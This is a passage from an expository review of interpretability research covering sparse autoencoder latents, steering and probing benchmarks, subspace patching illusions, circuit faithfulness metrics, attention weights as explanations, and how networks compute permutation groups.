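Some of the steering failures are less convincing. Slightly amplifying a tennis latent changed the model's answer about its favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only stronger amplification produced tennis. But the model's output is partly random, and the setup used one fixed random seed, so any small disturbance might have changed the answer from one popular sport to another. The published comparison does not include steering with a random direction of the same strength.

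Ronge and colleagues acknowledge that they chose their examples rather than drawing a representative sample. They argue that a method for safety-critical use should not have failures that are so easy to find. This is a reasonable argument against trusting descriptions without further checks, but the chosen examples don't show how common the failures are, or whether they are as common in Anthropic's much larger SAEs. The replication supports the claim that SAEs produce interpretable latents, but only for some latents, and a reader cannot identify those from the descriptions alone.

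### Different seeds, different latents

If latents were the model's own units, training two SAEs on the same activations should produce the same latents. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. Because latents have no natural order, they used an algorithm to pair the latents of the two SAEs in a way that maximized average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

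Only 42% of the latents were shared between runs, and only 30% were in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B. The share of unmatched latents fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in one still had no match in any of the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had accurate descriptions, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single SAE therefore probably misses features that another run would have found.

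The percentages depend a good deal on the setup. Overlap was higher with longer training and with the older type of SAE, which penalizes total coefficient size. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs of that type on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared. But overlap fell as dictionaries grew, which is evidence against the idea that larger SAEs will converge on the true list.

Leask and colleagues (2025) argued that SAE latents are not "canonical units", meaning entries in a single correct list that cannot be broken down further. When they varied the size of the dictionary, the latents changed, and a second SAE could split latents into more specific parts. Templeton and colleagues had already reported a similar observation. Their SAE with 1 million latents had one latent for San Francisco, the one with 4 million had two, and the one with 34 million had eleven, and the method provides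 no way to determine which number is right.

One reply is that two SAEs can find the same structure but divide it into different latents. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each latent reappeared. On average, a latent had a match in about 75% of the other runs. This is far above Paulo and Belrose's figures, probably in part because the dictionaries were smaller and only the decoder directions had to match.

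Most latents were either stable, reappearing in nearly every run, or unstable, reappearing in almost none. Gerasimov and colleagues found that switching off stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than switching off four times as many unstable ones. They chose that ratio to account for unstable latents being active less often. Descriptions of unstable latents also tended to concern fragments of words, and 39% of them included "substring", compared with 11% for stable latents.

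The individual unstable latents did not reappear across runs, but the team found that together they covered similar regions of activation space each time. Some overlap would occur anyway because these regions are large, with an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space. Stronger evidence comes from a classifier that was trained to recognise unstable latents by their direction in one SAE and worked almost as well on another.

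Paulo and Belrose still recommend treating a set of SAE latents as "a pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space". Their results and Leask's show that current SAEs do not yield one true list of features. Someone who wants to know roughly what information a layer carries may not need such a list, but its absence matters more for claims that depend on one particular latent, which another training run might not produce.

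### A defence of dense latents

Not every criticism of SAEs has held up either. Training pushes latents to be active rarely, but some are active on a large share of tokens. Ronge and colleagues list one that is active on 97% of tokens, although its description is "references to discussions or mentions of climate change and its impacts". Many researchers suspected that such dense latents were accidents of training.

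Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether dense latents come from the training procedure or from the model's activations. Using Gemma 2 2B, they removed the directions of an SAE's dense latents from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents, dense latents reappeared. Since the training procedure was the same both times, the cause seems to lie in the model's activations.

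They also identified what some of the dense latents do. Some track a token's position within its sentence or paragraph, which a model might well need at every token. Others promote words that begin with a certain letter, or affect how confident the model's prediction is.

One group of latents fits poorly with the idea that every latent has a fixed meaning. These latents come in opposed pairs that seem to follow whatever topics are present in the current context. In one text, a pair separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. For the pairs with the largest steering effects, a judging model tried to match the steered text to one of the two topics. The match was unclear in 2–5% of cases when the judge saw examples from the same context, and in 53–80% when the examples came from other contexts. So a latent can reflect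 something real in the model and still have no single description that works in every context.

### Steering and the choice of latents

To steer a model with latent j, a researcher replaces its value zⱼ with a chosen number α, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels out, and the activation h becomes

h′ = h + (α − zⱼ)dⱼ

Steering with an SAE feature means adding a multiple of one direction, as Nanda and colleagues did with Othello-GPT, except that their direction came from a probe. Many other methods also find directions or small weight changes that push a model towards a topic, so they are natural baselines.

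*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, made this comparison for 500 concepts. The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a judging model gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (c), for fluency (f) and for following the instruction (i). The overall score is the harmonic mean

3 / (1/c + 1/f + 1/i)

which counts as zero if any of the ratings is zero. A model that just repeats "bridge" therefore gets nothing. The table below gives results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B. LoRA is a cheap form of fine-tuning, ReFT-r1 is the AxBench team's own method for learning a direction with some supervision, and the difference in means simply subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it.

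| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent, as AxBench reported it | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latent, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latent, rerun with selected latents only | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The last two rows come from Arad and colleagues, who argued that AxBench had used the wrong latents. Researchers usually choose a latent by the texts that activate it, but a latent that detects a concept in the input may not make the model write about it. One latent in layer 8 was active on the word "primary", and amplifying it strongly made the model write "school school school", as if it were completing "primary school". Another, in layer 22, was not active on the tokens it promoted, but it made the model write coherent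 sentences about hair.

Arad and colleagues calculated an output score to find latents of the second type. They projected each latent's direction onto the vocabulary to see which 20 tokens it should promote, amplified the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", and checked whether one of those tokens became much more probable. Latents with high output scores were mostly in later layers and rarely responded to input containing the tokens they promoted. Keeping only latents with a score of at least 0.1 gave the results in the last row, which are two to three times AxBench's figures.

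Selection accounts for only part of that gain. At layer 31, rerunning the experiment without selection raised the score from 0.140 to 0.387. Arad and colleagues attribute this rise to different instructions or to instability in the judging model. Selection then added 0.083 at layer 31, compared with 0.253 at layer 20. The average also covers only the concepts whose latents passed the test, while the other methods were scored on all 500. If the latent for a user's concept fails, the user learns not to rely on it but still has no way to steer.

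Jørgensen and Hansen investigated whether the descriptions were the problem. They matched latents to tags that people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of using the automatic descriptions, and kept up to 50 of the best matches per site. With these labels, steering came close to AxBench's LoRA score on several sites. Leaving out the output score made little difference, so better labels may account for most of the improvement, which would fit what Ronge and colleagues found about misleading descriptions.

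But this comparison also favours the SAE. The researchers chose concepts for which a good latent existed, while the LoRA score came from AxBench's original concepts. The new concepts may have been easier, since prompting also scored higher on them than on the original ones. Prompting still beat the SAE, as it did in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, an attempt to recreate Anthropic's Golden Gate Bridge demonstration with an open model.

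The replies narrow AxBench's conclusion by showing that its low SAE scores came partly from which latents the team used and how they were labelled, so the scores don't fairly measure the best an SAE can do. AxBench in turn narrows the original steering claim, since latents can steer a model but, on this evidence, prompting usually works better. Jørgensen and Hansen accept this for practical use, and describe steering as a kind of controlled damage that is mainly useful for checking what a latent does.

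### Probing and the change of course at Google DeepMind

Researchers can also train probes on latents instead of raw activations, with an ordinary linear probe as the baseline. According to *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), earlier positive results on practical tasks each came from a single example, and the quality of their baselines varied.

In that paper, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared the two kinds of probe on many datasets, including conditions that should have favoured SAEs, such as little training data, wrong labels or test data from a different source. SAE probes sometimes did better on individual datasets. With so many datasets, this would happen by luck alone, so the team also tested whether adding SAE probes to a researcher's other methods improved results, and found no consistent gain.

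The team had published more hopeful results a few months earlier. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they say they "really wanted SAEs to win" but repeatedly found apparent advantages that vanished once they looked hard for a strong baseline.

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported similarly disappointing results. Their team had trained Gemma Scope, the public SAEs that many of the studies above used, so this correction came from within SAE research. They wanted to detect prompts in which a user intends harm, including when the prompt contains a jailbreak, which is text meant to get round the model's safeguards. They expected ordinary probes to do better on familiar data because these train directly on the labels. On new kinds of prompts, they expected SAE probes to do better because a probe limited to a few meaningful latents should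 have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources, including jailbreaks absent from the training set. The test set also included harmless prompts that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a harmful text in capitals. The linear probe had a nearly perfect AUROC of 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe using a single latent could not fit the training data. A probe using about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

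The researchers trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations to see whether the relevant information had been lost. These probes did almost as well as ordinary probes on familiar prompts but scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower than them on new prompts, so the SAEs were discarding information that mattered mainly for generalisation.

The linear probe had an AUROC of 0.999, so the SAE could at best match it. Smith and colleagues point out that the comparison was also somewhat unfair to SAEs. By inspecting latents, they had found that one for question marks separated the harmless training prompts from the harmful ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. Removing such patterns from the data helped the linear probe too. They were no longer sure that even a perfect SAE should beat a linear probe, since "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts.

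Smith and colleagues attributed their change of course to this result as well as AxBench, the probing results of Kantamneni and colleagues, and a negative study of SAEs for removing knowledge. The two sets of probing results are not fully independent, since Rajamanoharan and Nanda worked on both projects. The lack of clear successes concerned the team most, because successes should have been easier to find if SAEs were a great advance. They gave basic SAE research a lower priority for the time being and suggested that the field had over-invested in it, but they kept SAEs as one tool among others.

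### SAEs in late 2026

Researchers have continued to work on SAEs, often on the weaknesses that critics found. Smith and colleagues themselves saw Matryoshka SAEs, which change the training objective, as real progress on absorption. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines the instability of latents, and *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that combining similar latents improves steering. The critics seem to have won the argument that a latent can help reconstruct activations without being useful for steering, which *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) treats as established. Commercial use has been less steady. Goodfire, an interpretability company that had promoted steering with latents as an alternative to prompting and fine-tuning, retired its SAE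 demonstration and programming interface by February 2026.

In a 2026 position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that SAEs may be a poor choice for acting on known concepts, as in steering and probing, but are especially powerful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. DeepMind's question-mark latent is a good example, because the team doubted that linear probes alone would have revealed the problem.

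The case for using SAEs for discovery needs baselines too. Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAE latents to find flaws in datasets, but then found similar flaws by reading the texts that most activated an ordinary linear probe. The case would be stronger if SAEs regularly found things that such simple methods miss.

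## Checking the intervention: subspace patching and circuit scores

Steering, patching and ablation all give a network an activation that it did not compute. The later layers may respond to this activation through connections that the network does not use on ordinary text. The output can then change as a hypothesis predicts, even though the network normally reaches its answers in another way. This possibility casts doubt on results from patching along a single direction, and a related problem affects the scores that rate how well a circuit explains a behaviour.

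### A direction that works only when patched

Ordinary activation patching replaces a whole activation. Researchers who think that a feature is a direction can patch along that direction alone. Let a and b be the activations on prompts A and B, and let v be a vector of length 1. Patching from A into B along v gives

b + (v·a − v·b)v

which moves b to a's position along v and leaves the rest of b unchanged. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds v by gradient descent. It trains v so that the patch makes the network treat B as if it had the property of A that the researcher is looking for.

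Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can mislead. Take an activation with two coordinates. The first is +1 when a concept is present and −1 when it is absent, but it has no effect on the output. The second can affect the output, but it is 0 on every input. The network therefore makes no use of this activation for the concept. Patching from (+1, 0) into (−1, 0) has these results:

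| Patch along | Patched activation | Change in output |
|---|---|---|
| First axis | (+1, 0) | None |
| Second axis | (−1, 0) | None |
| Diagonal, (1, 1)/√2 | (0, 1) | Yes |
| Other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2 | (0, −1) | Yes, in the opposite direction |
| Both coordinates together | (+1, 0) | None |

On the first diagonal, the two activations are at +1/√2 and −1/√2, a difference of √2, so the patch adds √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (1, 1) to (−1, 0). The position along the diagonal varies with the concept because of the first coordinate, and changing it affects the output because of the second. Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate "causally disconnected" and the second "dormant".

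MLPs have many dimensions available for such combinations. In GPT-2 small, each MLP computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix maps to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore don't affect the output, but they can still vary with the text.

### Name positions in GPT-2

To look for real cases, the team used a task in which GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the name "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) had already described a circuit for this task, which it calls indirect object identification. In outline, some attention heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others send the position of the repeated name to the end of the sentence, and "name mover" heads use that position to avoid "John" and copy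 "Mary". The MLP in layer 8 lies between the last two groups of heads, but it did not seem to contribute much.

Makelov and colleagues trained one DAS direction for name position in this MLP and another in the residual stream just after it. They tested both directions on names and sentence templates not used in training. Their score is the percentage by which a patch reduces the logit difference between the right name and the wrong one. A score above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

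| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from everything that follows, so there they removed the part that the name movers cannot read.)

The residual-stream direction passed both checks. It was also close to the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention from one name to the other, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the team removed the part of it that cannot influence the output, and patching the whole MLP activation slightly favored the correct name. When the team repeated the search with an MLP that had random weights, they found a direction with an even stronger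 effect. The direction therefore seems to depend on the MLP's position in the network, not on anything the MLP has learned.

They found the same pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL. Patching along a DAS direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but removing the disconnected part of the direction eliminated the effect, and patching the whole MLP activation did almost nothing. They also showed that such a patch implies a rank-one edit with nearly the same effect, and that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 closely resemble such patches. This could explain why ROME works in layers where causal tracing finds little.

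Makelov and colleagues recommend patching in the residual stream, since everything computed earlier at that token has to pass through it. They also advise supporting a successful patch with other evidence, such as which components write the direction and which read it.

### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the method, which several of them had helped develop. Geiger had also helped write parts of the Makelov paper, and its three authors commented on a draft of the reply.

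Wu and colleagues argue that these directions reflect how networks represent things and are not illusions. Their main argument is that activations from real inputs vary along many directions, and there is no reason for them to avoid the dimensions that later layers ignore. A good description of a representation will therefore often have a disconnected part, so a test that removes this part may reject good descriptions.

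They demonstrate this on a toy network from the original paper. The network turns an input x into the hidden activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second value plus the third. Makelov and colleagues treat the third axis, (0, 0, 1), as the direction that carries the signal. Removing its disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this remainder has only 20% of the original effect, so the good direction seems to fail the test.

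However, this calculation uses the remainder at its reduced length, whereas patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, the original code rescales the vector, and this would make the loss even larger. In fact, putting the rescaled remainder, (0, 2, 1)/√5, into the patching formula restores the full effect. The test still fails to separate good directions from bad ones here, because the toy network's illusory direction, (1, 1, 0)/√2, leaves the same rescaled remainder and so passes too. The remainders match because the toy network outputs a single number, so only one direction of its hidden activation affects the output. In GPT-2, the MLP has 768 outputs, and the test gave very different results for different directions.

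The reply also questions whether the experiments found anything. It judges a direction by its interchange intervention accuracy, the share of patched runs in which the model gives the predicted answer. The MLP direction scored 4.2%, which the reply regards as a failure to find any relevant structure. The reply's own rerun gave about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, much the same as Makelov and colleagues' results.

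They argue that the logit-difference score can make a negligible effect look large. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%, although the model's behaviour has hardly changed. The warning is fair, but GPT-2 was much more confident than the model in this example. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to about 6.5 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components usually share a task, so three patches of this size would be enough to change the answer.

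The objection to the experiment on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction on each pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that one would expect this to work in many places, and that it supports only the uninteresting hypothesis that the network returns whatever answer the patch supplies. They want researchers to train on many examples and test on others, as the experiment on names did.

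Both sides would accept a direction that predicts the model's answers on new examples, but Makelov and colleagues also want evidence that the effect does not come from a dormant pathway. They concede that their results could also mean the MLP contains two real signals that normally cancel, like the two diagonals in the table. They consider this less likely because the effect also appears with random weights, and because the same reasoning would apply to nearly every MLP between two components that communicate. It would be surprising if all of these MLPs took part in the task.

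### Later tests for hidden pathways

Wu and colleagues' standard would be enough if high accuracy on new examples ruled out hidden pathways. Liu and Chen tested this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) by adding hidden pathways to four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt but could become active when an intervention pushed later layers outside their normal range. Liu and Chen switched the pathways off to identify which successful interventions had depended on them. They call such cases "pernicious", a term from *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), to distinguish them from harmless changes that later layers ignore.

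Liu and Chen trained DAS on the altered models, using a task in which the model chooses between "he" and "she". For three of the four types of pathway, 81–100% of DAS's successes came mainly from the added pathways. In GPT-2 small, DAS reached an accuracy of about 90% in this way, so a high score does not show that a direction belongs to the model's own mechanism. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, so following the advice to patch there is not enough to show this either.

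These results show that DAS will use a convenient hidden pathway if one exists, but not how often trained networks contain one. To find out, Liu and Chen took unmodified models and limited each later MLP neuron to the values it has in normal runs with the same answer. If the model's preference for that answer then fell by more than its typical size, the successful intervention had depended on abnormal activity. This was true of at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions. The share was higher in Qwen2.5-7B when they kept DAS away from the main direction in which activations vary. On subject–verb agreement, it was 49 of 154.

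However, the check has large gaps. It detected 80–94% of the cases where an intervention succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the added pathway was one of the three more visible types. It detected at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. It also doesn't cover attention.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found effects that such a check could miss. They asked why patching a learned direction often changes the output more than patching the whole activation. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching one DAS direction changed the model's verdict on film reviews three times as much as patching the entire final activation. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, as the diagonals' effects of +1 and −1 add up to 0. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the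 whole only if the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

The usual DAS training objective rewards larger effects, which favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training DAS to match the effect of patching the whole activation, most of the excess disappeared. In unmodified models, ordinary DAS also found directions that changed the output at places where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Most of these changes were small, and they depended largely on attention, which may be why Liu and Chen found so few cases.

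Tanyel and Ayvaz say that their comparison does not settle whether such effects are illusions. The two original teams measured nearly the same things in GPT-2, so part of their disagreement is about what a successful patch should show. A patch that works through a dormant pathway can still show that a direction can control the output. But the later evidence favours Makelov and colleagues if the claim is that the network normally uses that direction, because even a highly accurate patch is not enough to show this. Nobody yet knows how many published DAS results depend on pathways that the network does not normally use.

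Some researchers have changed their methods in response. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes patching in the residual stream and choosing subspaces for their independence from one another rather than their effect on the output. Choosing for independence is probably the more useful precaution, because it doesn't favor subspaces with large effects.

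### How well does the indirect-object circuit explain the task?

Circuit researchers usually intervene on whole components, so they don't have to choose a direction. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. They tested it by ablating the heads outside the circuit, as well as the circuit's own heads at token positions where it doesn't use them. They did not ablate the MLPs.

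Wang and colleagues replaced each ablated head's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. They did not set the outputs to zero because later components might rely on a head's average output. The full model had an average logit difference of 3.56 between the right and wrong names, and the circuit's differed from this by 0.46. They therefore reported that the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance, a measure known as faithfulness.

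They also showed that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. When they removed all the name movers from the model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because "backup" heads took over. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit, then searched for other sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. The largest gap they found was 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

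In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) examined how much the 87% depended on the test. Arthur Conmy, one of the circuit's discoverers, helped them. They list six choices that researchers make when they ablate parts of a model, and no two of the seven earlier papers they compared made all the same choices.

Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections between heads but tested it by ablating whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit instead, the median score rose well above 100%. Scores fell when they used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and when they ignored the circuit's token positions. Depending on the method, scores could be above 100% or below 0%. A score above 100% is a mismatch with the full model, because it means the circuit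 favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. The ablation must have removed something that weakened this preference.

Even the order of the arithmetic matters. Suppose that the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1:

- Averaging first gives (3 + 1)/(4 + 0.5), or 89%.
- Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 138%.

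Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences across prompts before dividing the circuit's by the full model's. Miller and colleagues divided for each prompt and then averaged, and got substantially higher scores. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, where scores varied widely and a few reached tens of thousands of percent. Values this extreme can occur when the full model's logit difference is close to zero, because the score divides by it.

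To find out whether one method was correct, Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers that other researchers had compiled from known programs. One of them calculates the proportion of characters so far that are "x", which requires each character's position. Setting activations to zero (zero ablation) destroys this information, so the connection that carries it seems necessary. Replacing them with activations from another input preserves the positions, so the connection seems unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had earlier tested three circuit-finding algorithms that swap in activations from other inputs, but they compared the results with the circuit required under zero ablation, so the algorithms appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of ablation for both, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

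They conclude that the ablation helps define the task. In the example with Mary and John, zero ablation tests for a circuit that also works out that the next word should be a name. Wang and colleagues' averages already supply that information, so their circuit only has to choose the right name. This narrows their claim. The circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance under one reasonable test, but that figure depends on the test as well as the circuit. The criticism largely doesn't affect the evidence for what the individual heads do, since much of that evidence came from studying what the heads attend to and copy.

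Later research suggests the size of the problem depends on the circuit. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) examined heads that let a model infer from examples that it should add one to every sum. Zero ablation, mean ablation and a third method all made the model return to ordinary addition every time. By contrast, *Circuit Condensation* (2026) used activations from altered prompts to find circuits for completing the documentation of Python functions. Under mean ablation, the circuits scored 0.00 in two models but still scored 0.92 in a third.

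Researchers have also made the scores themselves more informative. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, separates the aim of finding components that perform a task well from the aim of matching the full model. Scores above 100% count in a circuit's favour only under the first aim. It also measures each method at several circuit sizes. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) corrects for performance that remains when everything is ablated:

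faithfulness = (circuit − everything ablated) / (full model − everything ablated)

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) adds a baseline by comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit beat all of its random sets.

Even with these changes, researchers must still choose an ablation. A stricter test, causal scrubbing, replaces activations with ones from other inputs wherever the proposed explanation implies the swap should make no difference. It can require too much compute for large models, and explanations that pass easier tests may fail it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that even one part of causal scrubbing was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation, although the paper's models had been trained with few connections to make their circuits easier to understand.

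## Finding a rival explanation: attention weights and group multiplication

A paper's measurements can all be correct and its conclusion still wrong, because another explanation may fit them. The redescription of Othello-GPT's board was a mild case, since it left most of the original claim intact. In two disputes that went further, outside researchers accepted much of the original evidence but disagreed about what it showed.

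### Attention weights as explanations

Before transformers became standard, many text classifiers used a recurrent network, which reads a text in order and produces a vector hₜ for each word. An attention layer then gave each word a weight αₜ, with the weights adding up to 1, and the classifier based its prediction on the weighted sum Σₜ αₜhₜ. Researchers often displayed the weights as a heat map, which suggested that the highlighted words were responsible for the prediction.

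Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this idea. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation between the weights and a gradient-based measure of importance was only about 0.37, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then kept the trained network fixed and, for each text, searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01. They often found weights almost as different as their measure allowed. In one negative review, the network had attended mainly to "waste", but weights concentrated on "was" gave the same prediction.

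A little algebra shows why this is easy. A yes-or-no classifier computes its prediction from

θ·(Σₜ αₜhₜ) = Σₜ αₜsₜ, where sₜ = θ·hₜ

so the search has to preserve only one number, and an average IMDb review has 179 weights to adjust. A recurrent network also mixes information between words, so the vector at "was" may say a good deal about "waste". If s is the same for both words, moving all the attention from one to the other changes nothing.

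### The reply, and what "explanation" means

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), helped by the code that Jain and Wallace had released. They found the correlation results convincing but objected to the search for alternative attention weights. A real network computes its attention weights with trained parameters, so weights found separately for each text may be ones that no network would produce.

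"Attention is not not Explanation" first tested whether the classifiers needed attention at all by giving every word the same weight. On two news datasets, this barely lowered the F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms and has a maximum of 1), from 0.964 to 0.960 on one and from 0.942 to 0.934 on the other. If a network does just as well with equal weights, changing its attention weights cannot reveal much, so the paper dropped both datasets. It also trained eight networks from different random starts to measure how much the weights normally vary. They varied a lot for hospital patients without diabetes, which makes the very different weights found by the search in "Attention is not Explanation" less surprising for those patients.

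Next, they trained a second network, the adversary, to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. On IMDb, the adversary still reached an F1 of 0.906, while its weights diverged from the original ones by an average of 0.41 out of a maximum of 0.69. Rival weights therefore existed, but the text-by-text search had exaggerated how far they could move with little effect on the predictions.

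Finally, they supplied the weights to a simpler diagnostic model that sees each word in isolation. These are its F1 scores:

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| From the original network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

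The original weights helped, and on two datasets the adversary's were worse than equal weights. This is good evidence that the original weights pick out informative words, but weaker evidence that they explain the original network's predictions better than the adversary's weights explain the adversary's predictions. If the adversary has moved the information about "waste" to the position of "was", it should attend to "was", but a model that sees only the word "was" gets no benefit from that weight.

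Much of the remaining disagreement was about the word "explanation". Jain and Wallace wanted a faithful explanation, one that gives the actual reason for the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that other researchers want only a plausible one, which makes sense to people. Several plausible explanations can coexist, as Jain and Wallace had noted, so finding a second one does not refute the first, and testing them requires human judges. For faithful explanations, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the original requirement, and they agree that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious. The dispute narrowed both claims. Attention weights can be informative without being the only true account of a prediction, and the evidence against them is strongest for recurrent networks on two-way classification.

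Later papers disagreed about the trained adversary. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) objects that if an adversary must copy the original model's mistakes, it will tend to rely on the same patterns and therefore have similar attention weights. If so, the test understates how different the weights could be. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that training an adversary failed to produce different weights on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Both tasks may leave the adversary less freedom than predicting a yes-or-no label does.

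### Two ways to combine permutations

The dispute was hard to settle because nobody knew how these classifiers worked. A small network trained on a mathematical task is a better test case because researchers understand the task and can run every possible input.

A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone. For example, there are six ways to rearrange three people in three seats, including leaving everyone in place, and doing one rearrangement after another always gives one of the six. These rearrangements, or permutations, form the group S₃. The corresponding group for five people, S₅, has 120 members. In the task, a network receives two permutations and has to output their combination.

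A network could do this with matrices. If the seats are at the corners of an equilateral triangle, each permutation is a rotation or reflection of the triangle, which a 2×2 matrix ρ can describe. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix of the combined permutation. Such an assignment of matrices is called a representation, and it is irreducible if it does not split into smaller ones. The network could find the combination of a and b by scoring every candidate c on the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. This product is the identity matrix, with trace 2, when c is correct, and the trace is 0 or −1 for every other candidate.

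The other way uses cosets. The two permutations that keep the person in seat 1 in place form a subgroup, meaning that combining them always gives one of the two. Following both with the same permutation gives a coset of that subgroup. There are three such cosets, each containing the permutations that send the person in seat 1 to a particular seat. Grouping the permutations by who ends up in seat 3 gives the cosets of another subgroup.

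These two sortings are enough to tell whether a combination moves the person in seat 1 to seat 3. Suppose that the first permutation moves that person to seat i, and the second fills seat 3 from seat j. The answer is yes exactly when i = j. A network can give the seats the values v = −2, 0 and 2 and use two neurons:

max(0, vᵢ − vⱼ) and max(0, vⱼ − vᵢ)

Both are zero only when i = j. Nine such tests, one for each pair of starting and final seats, identify the combination without any matrix multiplication.

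### Matrices or cosets?

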